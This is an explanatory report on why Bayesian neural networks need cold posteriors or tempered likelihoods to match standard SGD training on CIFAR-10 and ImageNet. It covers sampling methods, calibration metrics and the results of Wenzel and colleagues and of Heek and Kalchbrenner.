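# Why Bayesian neural networks need special tricks to match standard training on large image datasets

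## What a Bayesian neural network computes and how it is judged

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, instead of one fixed value for each. Ordinary training searches for a single good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, giving more influence to those that fit the data better and were more plausible before the data were seen. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, credit work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s with popularising the idea. It is appealing for image classification because a single network often gives far too much probability to the label it predicts. Averaging should make predictions more cautious where the data allow the networks to disagree.

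On standard image datasets, though, applying the averaging rule exactly as the theory prescribes has often given worse predictions than ordinary training. The methods that caught up relied on adjustments the theory does not call for, such as sharpening the distribution over weights or changing the number of training images used in the formulas. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) wrote in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that they knew of no publicised industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network as of early 2020.

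### One loss, used in two ways

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, standard training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \Omega(w).$$

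The sum is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct labels. The regulariser $\Omega(w)$ is usually weight decay, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which discourages large weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises the loss in small steps. At each step, it estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of images and moves the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss.

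The Bayesian calculation needs two ingredients. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights assumed before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the observed labels, which is the product of the individual terms $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data $D$ are in:

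$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every $w$, so only the product on top matters for comparing settings. Taking its negative logarithm gives the posterior energy,

$$U(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w),$$

and the posterior is then proportional to $\exp(-U(w))$. Settings with low energy have high posterior density.

Dividing the energy $U(w)$ by $n$ gives the training loss $L(w)$, with the regulariser $\Omega(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\log p(w)$. If the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $a$, the regulariser is $\|w\|^2/(2na)$ up to a constant. This is weight decay, and a narrower prior makes it stronger. SGD with weight decay therefore moves towards a peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Standard training and a Bayesian neural network can share the same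 loss, but standard training minimises it, while the Bayesian network uses it to define a posterior and averages predictions over that posterior.

Published comparisons seldom use the same settings for the Bayesian network and the conventionally trained one. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 for their main image posterior, but tuned their SGD baseline separately and chose a weight-decay coefficient of 0.002 on 50,000 images. If that coefficient multiplies the squared weights directly, it corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.002) = 0.005$, which is 200 times smaller. A gap between the two networks' results therefore reflects the difference in settings as well as the difference between optimising and averaging.

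The averaging step has its own name, the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)}).$$

The approximation on the right uses $S$ settings drawn from the posterior. Draws land more often where the posterior is high, so the weighting has already happened and a plain average is enough. Suppose three draws classify one photograph:

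| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Network C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The averaged prediction is still "cat", but with a probability of 55 per cent, while network A alone gives 90 per cent. This method averages the networks' full sets of probabilities, which is different from taking a majority vote or averaging the networks' weights.

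### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can evaluate the integral for a modern network, because $w$ has millions of dimensions and the posterior has many separate peaks. Most practical methods either fit a simple distribution to the posterior or draw samples from it. (A cheaper relative, the Laplace approximation, places a Gaussian around an already trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there.)

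Variational inference does the fitting. It chooses a family of manageable distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The expectation is higher when networks drawn from $q$ fit the labels better. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$ under $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals the prior and grows as $q$ moves away from it. With $\lambda = 1$, the whole expression is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. Since $\log p(D)$ is constant, raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

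The usual family is the mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as an independent Gaussian with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. That doubles the number of quantities to learn. It also rules out any correlation between weights, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, note. With a Gaussian prior of variance $a$, each weight adds

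$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mu^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma^2}{a} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{a}\right]$$

to the KL term. The part with $\mu^2$ is weight decay again. The rest is smallest when $\sigma^2 = a$, so the KL term pulls the uncertainty of every weight back towards the prior's, and the data have to pull against it. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 weakens that pull.

Sampling methods leave the shape of the posterior open and send a simulated particle wandering over the energy surface, recording where it goes. In stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC), the particle has a position $w$ and a momentum $m$, and in its basic form each step computes

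$$m \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla\tilde{U}(w) + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\;r, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h\,m.$$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a friction constant and $r$ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The gradient $\nabla\tilde{U}$ is computed on a small batch of images and scaled up to stand for the full dataset. $T$ is the temperature, and setting $T = 1$ targets the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0$ the added noise disappears and the update becomes SGD with momentum, so SG-MCMC is closely related to standard training. SG-MCMC's errors come from the noisy batch gradient and from the finite steps, which only roughly follow the continuous motion that the theory describes. A smaller step size reduces both errors but slows exploration.

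Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes these errors by brute force. Each round gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion for a set distance using gradients from the whole dataset, and then checks the result. With $H = U(w)/T + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$ as the particle's total energy, the sampler accepts the end point with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

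and otherwise stays where it was. This check corrects for the finite step size, and in the limit of a long run the samples come from the exact posterior. SG-MCMC omits the check because it is too expensive. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how delicate the procedure is for a 20-layer image classifier. At a step size of 0.00001 the average acceptance probability was 72 per cent, and at 0.0005 it was 12.5 per cent. Small steps mean many gradients. One sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and the team spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. They offered HMC as a measuring instrument and made no claim for it as a practical method.

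### Cold posteriors, tempered likelihoods and temperature scaling

The temperature $T$ can enter Bayes' rule in two places, and papers do not always say which they mean. A cold posterior raises everything to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\right]^{1/T} = e^{-U(w)/T}.$$

A tempered likelihood leaves the prior alone:

$$p_{\text{temp}}(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

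In both, $T = 1$ is standard Bayesian inference. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as copying every training image $1/T$ times, so at $T = 0.1$ a dataset of 50,000 images counts as 500,000. Wenzel and colleagues describe this as overcounting the evidence. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explain that tempering the likelihood concentrates the posterior around settings with high likelihood when $T$ is below 1 and gives the prior more influence when $T$ is above 1.

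Variational inference reaches the tempered likelihood through the weight $\lambda$ on its KL term. Dividing the variational objective by $\lambda$ does not move its maximum, and leaves

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right).$$

Weighting the KL term of the ELBO by $\lambda$ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/\lambda$, which is a tempered likelihood at $T = \lambda$. Setting the dataset size in the algorithm to five times its true value has the same effect as setting $\lambda = 1/5$.

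For a Gaussian prior the cold posterior and the tempered likelihood turn into each other. With prior variance $a$, the log prior is $-\|w\|^2/2a$ plus a constant. The cold posterior multiplies it by $1/T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2a}\right) = -\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\,(Ta)}.$$

The right-hand side is the log density of a Gaussian with variance $Ta$. A cold posterior at temperature $T$ with prior variance $a$ is therefore the same as a posterior that combines the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$ with a prior of variance $Ta$. At $T = 0.1$ and $a = 1$, the cold posterior counts the data ten times and uses a prior variance of 0.1. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) uses this conversion to apply results about cold posteriors to tempered likelihoods and vice versa, which is valid as long as the prior variance is also rescaled.

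Cooling can change the shape of other priors, although Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that any proper prior with a bounded density remains proper. A Student-t prior with $\nu$ degrees of freedom becomes one with $(\nu + 1)/T - 1$, so three degrees of freedom at $T = 0.5$ become seven, and a prior chosen for its heavy tails ends up with lighter ones. Cold posteriors and tempered likelihoods also behave differently when the prior is fixed. Kapoor and colleagues show that in linear regression a cold posterior keeps the standard posterior's mean and multiplies its covariance by $T$, while a tempered likelihood also moves the mean. As $T$ approaches zero, the cold posterior concentrates on the MAP solution, which is also the target of regularised training.

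Terminology varies between papers. Arbel and colleagues call a posterior "tempered" when the whole posterior is raised to a power. This report calls that a "cold posterior" and uses "tempered likelihood" when only the likelihood is raised to a power. The "cold posterior effect" is the finding that predictions on new data are best at some temperature below 1.

Temperature scaling is different from changing the posterior temperature. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided all of a finished classifier's logits by one positive number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. Dividing the logits of network A above by 2 would turn its probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 into about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does accuracy. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that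 no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. The posterior temperature acts earlier, by affecting which weights enter the average, and can change the predicted class. An overconfident classifier needs a divisor above 1, which flattens its outputs, while a cold posterior has $T$ below 1, which sharpens the distribution over weights.

Dividing the logits by a temperature inside the likelihood affects which weights the posterior favours, but it is still not equivalent to tempering the likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, a uniform prior, and one observed head. Standard inference gives an expected probability of heads of 2/3. Tempering the likelihood at $T = 0.1$ counts the head ten times and raises the figure to 11/12. Dividing the logit by 0.1 instead makes the likelihood close to a step function at one half, so almost any bias towards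 heads explains the observation equally well. The expected probability then stays at about 3/4 however low the temperature goes, because the softmax renormalises the divided scores and removes the extra evidence. In their experiments with an 18-layer network on small photographs, dividing the logits inside the likelihood did not remove the cold posterior effect.

### The scores and the datasets

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability, regardless of how high that probability is. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability itself. It is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over test images, which is the same cross-entropy used in training, and lower is better. Expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true label probabilities.

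If the photograph in the earlier table shows a dog, networks A, B and C have NLLs of 2.53, 1.05 and 0.22, which average 1.27. The averaged prediction has an NLL of $-\log 0.41 = 0.89$. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of an averaged prediction is never worse than the average of the members' NLLs. It can easily be worse than the best member's, though. If the photograph shows a cat, the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.60, while network A alone has 0.11. Averaging is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as networks drawn from the posterior do on average, but it may not beat one carefully trained network.

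Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct, where confidence means the probability of the top class. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

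Take 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence range | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.07 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.06$, or 6 per cent. Overall confidence (81 per cent) exceeds overall accuracy (77 per cent) by only 4 points, because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, so the errors partly cancel. Guo and colleagues typically measured an ECE between 4 and 10 per cent on the standard networks of 2017, using 15 bins.

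A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a classifier is good. Arbel and colleagues repeat the example of a classifier that ignores the image and always reports the overall class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each class a probability of 10 per cent, is right 10 per cent of the time, and has a perfect ECE of zero. Its NLL is $\log 10$, about 2.3, which is very poor. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and covers only the top class. NLL and ECE therefore need to be read together with accuracy, because a method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

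Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour, 32 by 32 pixels, and divided into ten classes. The classification version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. It has roughly 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, at higher resolution, and typically needs networks of 50 layers or more, where 20 might be enough for CIFAR-10. Arbel and colleagues observed in 2023 that most papers on Bayesian neural networks left out ImageNet because it required too much computation. The most exact studies of the posterior use CIFAR-10 or smaller problems, so their findings may not fully apply to ImageNet.

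### Why a temperature of 1 should be best

Suppose a network's weights are drawn from the prior, and the network labels the training images and a new image at random according to its own probabilities. For someone who knows the prior, the architecture and the training labels, but not the weights, Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of the weights, which is the posterior at $T = 1$. The Bayesian model average is then the exact distribution of the new label. Since the true label probabilities minimise expected NLL, no other temperature can achieve a lower NLL on average over repeated draws of weights and labels. Another temperature may still do better on a single dataset by chance.

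Simulations have given the same result. Wenzel and colleagues generated data this way for small networks with one to three layers of ten units, and both HMC and SG-MCMC predicted best at $T = 1$. Aitchison drew 50 data points from a known Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and varied $\lambda$ in variational inference. The best $\lambda$ was 1 for both regression and classification.

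The argument requires the prior, the likelihood and the inference all to be right, and each is open to doubt for photographs. The prior is doubtful because nobody believes that a network with random Gaussian weights generated ImageNet's labels. The likelihood does not describe how people selected and checked those labels, or the random cropping and flipping of images that training usually includes. The inference is approximate because exact inference would take too much computation. Predictions at $T = 1$ have often been poor on real images, and Wenzel and colleagues reason that when this happens "there are only three possible areas to examine", namely the prior, the likelihood and the inference. The rival explanations fall into the same three groups.

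If an ingredient is faulty, the guarantee for $T = 1$ no longer holds, but the best temperature could be above or below 1. Before the cold posterior effect was named, statisticians who worked on misspecified models mostly recommended temperatures above 1, so that the posterior would concentrate more slowly when the model could not be trusted. Image classifiers do better at temperatures below 1, so an explanation must also account for the direction.

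## What happens when the posterior is sampled at the standard temperature

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues tested the standard posterior on two small networks that ordinary training handles well. They sampled weights at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0001 and compared the averaged predictions with those of a single network trained by SGD. At $T = 1$, an average over 27 networks classified 88.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The SGD network reached 92.22 per cent, so the Bayesian average made about one and a half times as many errors. As the temperature was lowered, the Bayesian average matched the SGD network's accuracy and then exceeded it.

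### The networks and the sampler

The image classifier was ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The team started from a public example in the Keras software library and kept two standard techniques, batch normalisation and data augmentation. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. For data augmentation, the training code flipped images left to right at random, padded them with four blank pixels on each side and cropped them back to their original size at a random position. The prior variance was 1.

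The second network, a CNN-LSTM, combines a convolutional layer with a recurrent one. It classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. It uses no batch normalisation or data augmentation, so neither could explain a cold posterior effect on this task.

The sampler simulates Langevin dynamics, the continuous motion that the basic SG-MCMC step approximates. The temperature sets the strength of the random kicks, and therefore how high the particle tends to travel above the valley floors of the energy surface. Wenzel and colleagues refined the basic step in two ways. First, they gave each group of weights a mass $M$, which multiplies the kicks by $M^{1/2}$ and divides each movement of the weights by $M$.

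The step size $h$ and the friction $\gamma$ come from familiar SGD settings. A learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum decay of 0.98 on 50,000 images give $h = \sqrt{0.1/50{,}000} \approx 0.0014$ and $\gamma = 0.02/h \approx 14$. With a mass of 1 and a temperature of $T$, the noise added to the momentum at each step has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\gamma h T}$, which is 0.2 at $T = 1$ and 0.002 at $T = 0.0001$.

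The masses are a form of preconditioning. Gradients within one layer tend to be of similar size, but they can differ a lot between layers, so a step that suits one layer may be too large for another. Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the sampler measures the gradients of each weight matrix and bias vector over 32 batches without moving the weights. Those with larger gradients get a larger mass and move more slowly, while the one with the smallest gradients keeps a mass of 1. The masses stay fixed between measurements because letting them vary continuously with the weights would distort the sampled distribution, unless the algorithm also computed a correction that requires a lot of computation.

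The second refinement is a cyclical step size,

$$h_k = \frac{h_0}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{L}\right)\right],$$

where $k$ counts the steps within a cycle of length $L$. Large steps at the start of a cycle let the particle explore. The steps shrink to almost nothing by the end, where the simulation is most accurate, and the sampler records one network there before the next cycle begins.

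The CIFAR-10 run lasted 1,500 epochs, compared with 200 for the SGD baseline. Sampling started at epoch 150, and each 50-epoch cycle produced one network, for a total of 27. The IMDB run lasted 500 epochs and produced seven networks.

### Results at different temperatures

On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved clearly once the temperature fell below 0.1. The improvement lasted down to $T = 0.0001$, where the averaged prediction was better than both the standard posterior and the SGD network. ECE and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label) also improved. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

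Wenzel and colleagues published their low-temperature results mainly as curves. Izmailov and colleagues later ran the same code and reported numbers for CIFAR-10 at two temperatures, along with a new IMDB result at $T = 1$.

| Run | Temperature | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues | 1 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| CIFAR-10, rerun by Izmailov and colleagues | 1 | 87.46% | 0.376 |
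| CIFAR-10, rerun by Izmailov and colleagues | 0.1 | 91.12% | 0.282 |
| IMDB, Wenzel and colleagues | 1 | 81.95% | 0.425 |
| IMDB, rerun by Izmailov and colleagues | 1 | 85.5% | 0.35 |

The CIFAR-10 result held up in the rerun, where cooling to $T = 0.1$ gained 3.7 percentage points and cut the NLL by a quarter. The IMDB result looks much less reliable, because the code's default settings gave 3.5 points more at $T = 1$ than the original paper had reported. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, trained the same kind of CNN-LSTM, with 2.7 million weights, and found only a very mild cold posterior effect with SG-MCMC. However, they used a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so this was not a strict replication.

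The IMDB comparison also favoured SGD. The SGD network began to overfit after about ten epochs, and Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any of the 50 epochs, which meant using the test labels to choose the stopping point.

This weakens the paper's case that the effect reaches beyond image classifiers with augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 itself, the same sampler predicted best at $T = 1$ when the training images were left unaltered. Wenzel and colleagues' firmest result is that a common image-classification recipe, augmentation included, predicts worse at $T = 1$ than at lower temperatures.

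### How accurate was the sampler?

Poor predictions at $T = 1$ are evidence against the posterior only if the sampler reached it. Wenzel and colleagues therefore used two measurements from molecular simulation that nobody had applied to SG-MCMC before. Both estimate the particle's actual temperature, which should match the temperature in the formula.

The kinetic temperature uses the momentum. For a group of $d$ weights it is

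$$\hat{T}_K = \frac{m^\top M^{-1} m}{d}.$$

In a perfect simulation the momentum is Gaussian, so for a group of $d$ weights, $d\,\hat{T}_K/T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. This gives an exact range for the readings of $\hat{T}_K$ in each group. With 1,000 weights and $T = 1$, for example, 99 per cent of readings should fall between about 0.89 and 1.12. A reading above this range means errors from the batches or the finite step size are heating the particle.

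The configurational temperature uses the weights and the slope of the energy:

$$\hat{T}_C = \frac{w^\top \nabla U(w)}{d}.$$

Its average should also equal $T$. For one weight, integration by parts gives

$$\int w\,U'(w)\,e^{-U(w)/T}\,dw = T\int e^{-U(w)/T}\,dw,$$

and dividing by the integral on the right turns the left side into the average of $w\,U'(w)$. Only the average is known here, so this measurement has no exact range to go with it.

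The team ran the sampler at $T = 1$ with and without its two refinements. In an accurate simulation, 99 per cent of the kinetic temperature readings should fall inside their ranges, and the configurational temperature should average 1.

| Task and refinements | Kinetic readings in range | Mean configurational temperature | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, both | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
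| CIFAR-10, cyclical steps only | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| CIFAR-10, preconditioning only | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% | 0.381 |
| CIFAR-10, neither | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% | 0.507 |
| IMDB, both | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% | 0.425 |
| IMDB, cyclical steps only | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% | 0.693 |
| IMDB, preconditioning only | 49% | 0.99 | 74.5% | 0.579 |
| IMDB, neither | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% | 0.698 |

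Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the full method simulates the dynamics accurately on both tasks. The kinetic readings support this conclusion for CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy also stays between 86.9 and 88.5 per cent whether or not the simulation is accurate, so removing the remaining simulation error seems unlikely to close the four-point gap between the sampler and SGD.

On IMDB, the configurational temperature is a weak test. The version with neither refinement has a nearly perfect mean of 1.01, yet it classifies reviews as positive or negative no better than chance. The problem does show up in the kinetic readings, and even the full method falls somewhat short of 99 per cent on this task.

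Neither measurement can detect a particle that is stuck in one region of the posterior. Its momentum can still have the right distribution there, and the integration by parts still works if the density is negligible at the region's edge. Both temperatures would then be correct even though the sampler missed most of the networks that belong in the average.

The measurements are also less reassuring at low temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues state that their other experiments passed the checks, but the detailed comparison above covers only $T = 1$. According to *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), simulation generally becomes less accurate as the temperature falls, because errors from batches and finite steps grow relative to the randomness in the momentum. The random kicks to the momentum are a hundred times smaller at $T = 0.0001$ than at $T = 1$, and there is no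 reason to expect the batch noise to shrink in proportion. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), kinetic temperatures generally matched their targets, but the configurational estimates were noisier and sometimes fell below zero near $T = 0$. The good predictions at very low temperatures may therefore not come from an accurate sample of the cold posterior.

### Other possible faults in the sampling

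SG-MCMC omits the accept-or-reject check that makes HMC exact. To test whether this matters, Wenzel and colleagues ran both samplers on the artificial data described earlier, and both predicted best at $T = 1$. The networks had at most a few hundred weights and learned from 100 data points, each with five inputs and one of three classes. For HMC, the researchers discarded the first 5,000 samples, then drew 25,000 more and kept every tenth. The KL divergence between the two samplers' predictions was around 0.00001 for one-layer networks and 0.001 for deeper ones.

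This shows that leaving out the check does not by itself produce a cold posterior effect. But the comparison used the full dataset at every step, so it could not detect any harm from small batches. Matt Graham, in online notes on the paper, doubts that the result applies to more realistic models and data. When Izmailov and colleagues compared the same sampler with HMC on CIFAR-10, the two predicted the same class for 91 per cent of test images, compared with 94 per cent for separate HMC chains.

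Wenzel and colleagues tested batch noise separately by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with 32, 64, 128 and 256 images per batch. The best temperature was below 1 every time. The smallest batches, which have the noisiest gradients, gave the lowest NLL, the opposite of what we would expect if gradient noise caused the poor performance at $T = 1$. But even 256 images are only about 0.5 per cent of the training set, so the experiment does not show what would happen with exact gradients. The IMDB results are again less clear. Izmailov and colleagues point out that in the original paper's batch-size plot, the CNN-LSTM performs well at $T = 1$ when the batches are large.

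An average over 27 networks might also be too small. Networks sampled at $T = 1$ differ more from one another than those sampled at low temperatures, so their average needs more members to settle down. The team estimated how far a larger ensemble could improve by fitting the curve

$$C(S) = C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2}$$

to the test NLL of ensembles with $S$ networks. For CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$, the estimate for an infinitely large ensemble was 0.341, only slightly better than the 0.358 they had measured. Low temperatures remained better on both tasks. The estimate assumes that later samples would resemble the earlier ones, so it says nothing about regions of the posterior that the sampler had not visited.

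The last of these tests checked whether long sampling runs leave the favourable area where SGD starts. SGD begins from carefully scaled random weights and tends to find solutions that work well on new images, even though many other solutions fit the training data equally well. Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, switched to SG-MCMC for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The network returned to its usual SGD accuracy and NLL.

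SGD could therefore still recover from where sampling had left the weights. But the test does not show that networks sampled at $T = 1$ share SGD's bias toward good solutions. That bias could come from how SGD updates the weights as well as from where it starts, and SGD ran last in this experiment.

Wenzel and colleagues judged their sampler accurate enough and then examined the prior. They found the effect at every prior variance they tried. Their checks make a large simulation error on CIFAR-10 unlikely, but give much less assurance that 27 networks from a single run represent the whole posterior.

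### Low temperatures in earlier papers

The same paper surveys earlier work and reports low temperatures in many successful Bayesian neural networks. Among the SG-MCMC papers, Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001. A programming mistake led Li and colleagues (2016) to use a temperature of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also lowered the temperature by accident in their original code, to $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.0045, and added a study of tempering when they revised the paper.

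In variational inference, the same adjustment is a KL weight $\lambda$ below 1. Zhang and colleagues (2018) used 1/2 and 1/10, and Bae and colleagues (2018) tuned the weight but did not report its value. Osawa and colleagues (2019) got 1/5 and 1/10 by multiplying the dataset size by a "data augmentation factor". Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used the smallest weights, between 0.00001 and 0.001, which is equivalent to counting every training label between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

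Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$. Their survey found that several groups had used low temperatures, with two different families of methods, so their own result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one sampler. But a paper that used a low temperature did not necessarily try $T = 1$ and find it worse, especially if the low temperature was a mistake. A few direct comparisons provide better evidence. Baldock and Marzari had published a similar plot of performance against temperature in 2019, and the revised paper by Zhang and colleagues included another.

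### Sampling on ImageNet

*Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification* (Heek and Kalchbrenner, 2019), one of the papers in the survey, introduced an SG-MCMC sampler, Adaptive Thermostat Monte Carlo (ATMC), and applied it to ImageNet. Heek and Kalchbrenner believed they were the first to train networks successfully on ImageNet with a Markov chain method.

ATMC deals with the heat that comes from small batches. A sampler could compensate by adding less noise of its own, but the amount of batch noise is unknown and differs between weights. ATMC therefore gives each weight a thermostat, a number $\xi$ that changes with that weight's momentum $m$ and mass $M$:

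$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = \frac{m^2}{M} - 1.$$

At the intended temperature, $m^2/M$ averages 1 and $\xi$ stays level on average. If the weight moves too energetically, $\xi$ rises, and if it moves too little, $\xi$ falls. The thermostat then sets the strength of the added noise and the friction,

$$\text{noise} = \max(D - \xi,\,0), \qquad \text{friction} = \max(D,\,\xi),$$

where $D$ is a constant chosen in advance. Take $D = 1$. When $\xi = 0.3$, the sampler adds noise of strength 0.7 and leaves the batches to supply the rest. When $\xi = 1.5$, the batches are already too noisy, so the sampler adds nothing and raises the friction to 1.5. When $\xi = -0.2$, the weight is moving too slowly and the added noise goes up to 1.2.

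An older design, the Nosé–Hoover thermostat, always adds noise of strength $D$ and sets the friction to $D + \xi$. Noisy batches then slow the sampler down, because it can remove the energy they add only by increasing the friction. The friction can also become negative, which amplifies the momentum, and Heek and Kalchbrenner found that this could make the momentum explode. They also limited how far any weight can move in one step.

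The thermostat's correction is exact only if the batch noise is Gaussian, independent between weights and equally strong everywhere on the energy surface. Heek and Kalchbrenner did not expect these conditions to hold in practice, so they shrank the step size, in cycles like those of Wenzel and colleagues, to reduce the resulting bias.

They also had to change the network. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, and the random choice of batch acts as extra noise in the weights. This noise helps ordinary training to generalise. ATMC already adds as much noise as it needs, and the two together made the network underfit. Heek and Kalchbrenner removed batch normalisation and used three substitutes to keep the signals in the network at a workable size:

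- SELU, an activation function that pushes signals towards a mean of zero and a variance of one.
- A simplified version of Fixup, an initialisation scheme that starts the last layer of each residual branch at a small scale so that signals do not grow with depth.
- Weight normalisation, which stores the length and the direction of each weight vector separately.

The SGD network without batch normalisation also used this design, called ResNet++, while the one with batch normalisation was a standard ResNet. The CIFAR-10 networks had 56 layers and the ImageNet networks had 50.

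| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without batch normalisation | 91.5% | 0.370 | 70.9% | 1.24 |
| SGD with batch normalisation | 94.4% | 0.243 | 76.2% | 0.947 |
| ATMC, one network | 92.4% | 0.303 | 74.2% | 1.08 |
| ATMC, average | 93.9% | 0.194 | 77.5% | 0.883 |
| Nosé–Hoover, average | 93.5% | 0.211 | 76.4% | 0.941 |

On ImageNet, the ATMC average was 1.3 points more accurate than the standard network and had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL). A single ATMC network was two points less accurate than the standard one, so the gain came from averaging. On CIFAR-10, the average again had a lower NLL but was slightly less accurate than the standard network.

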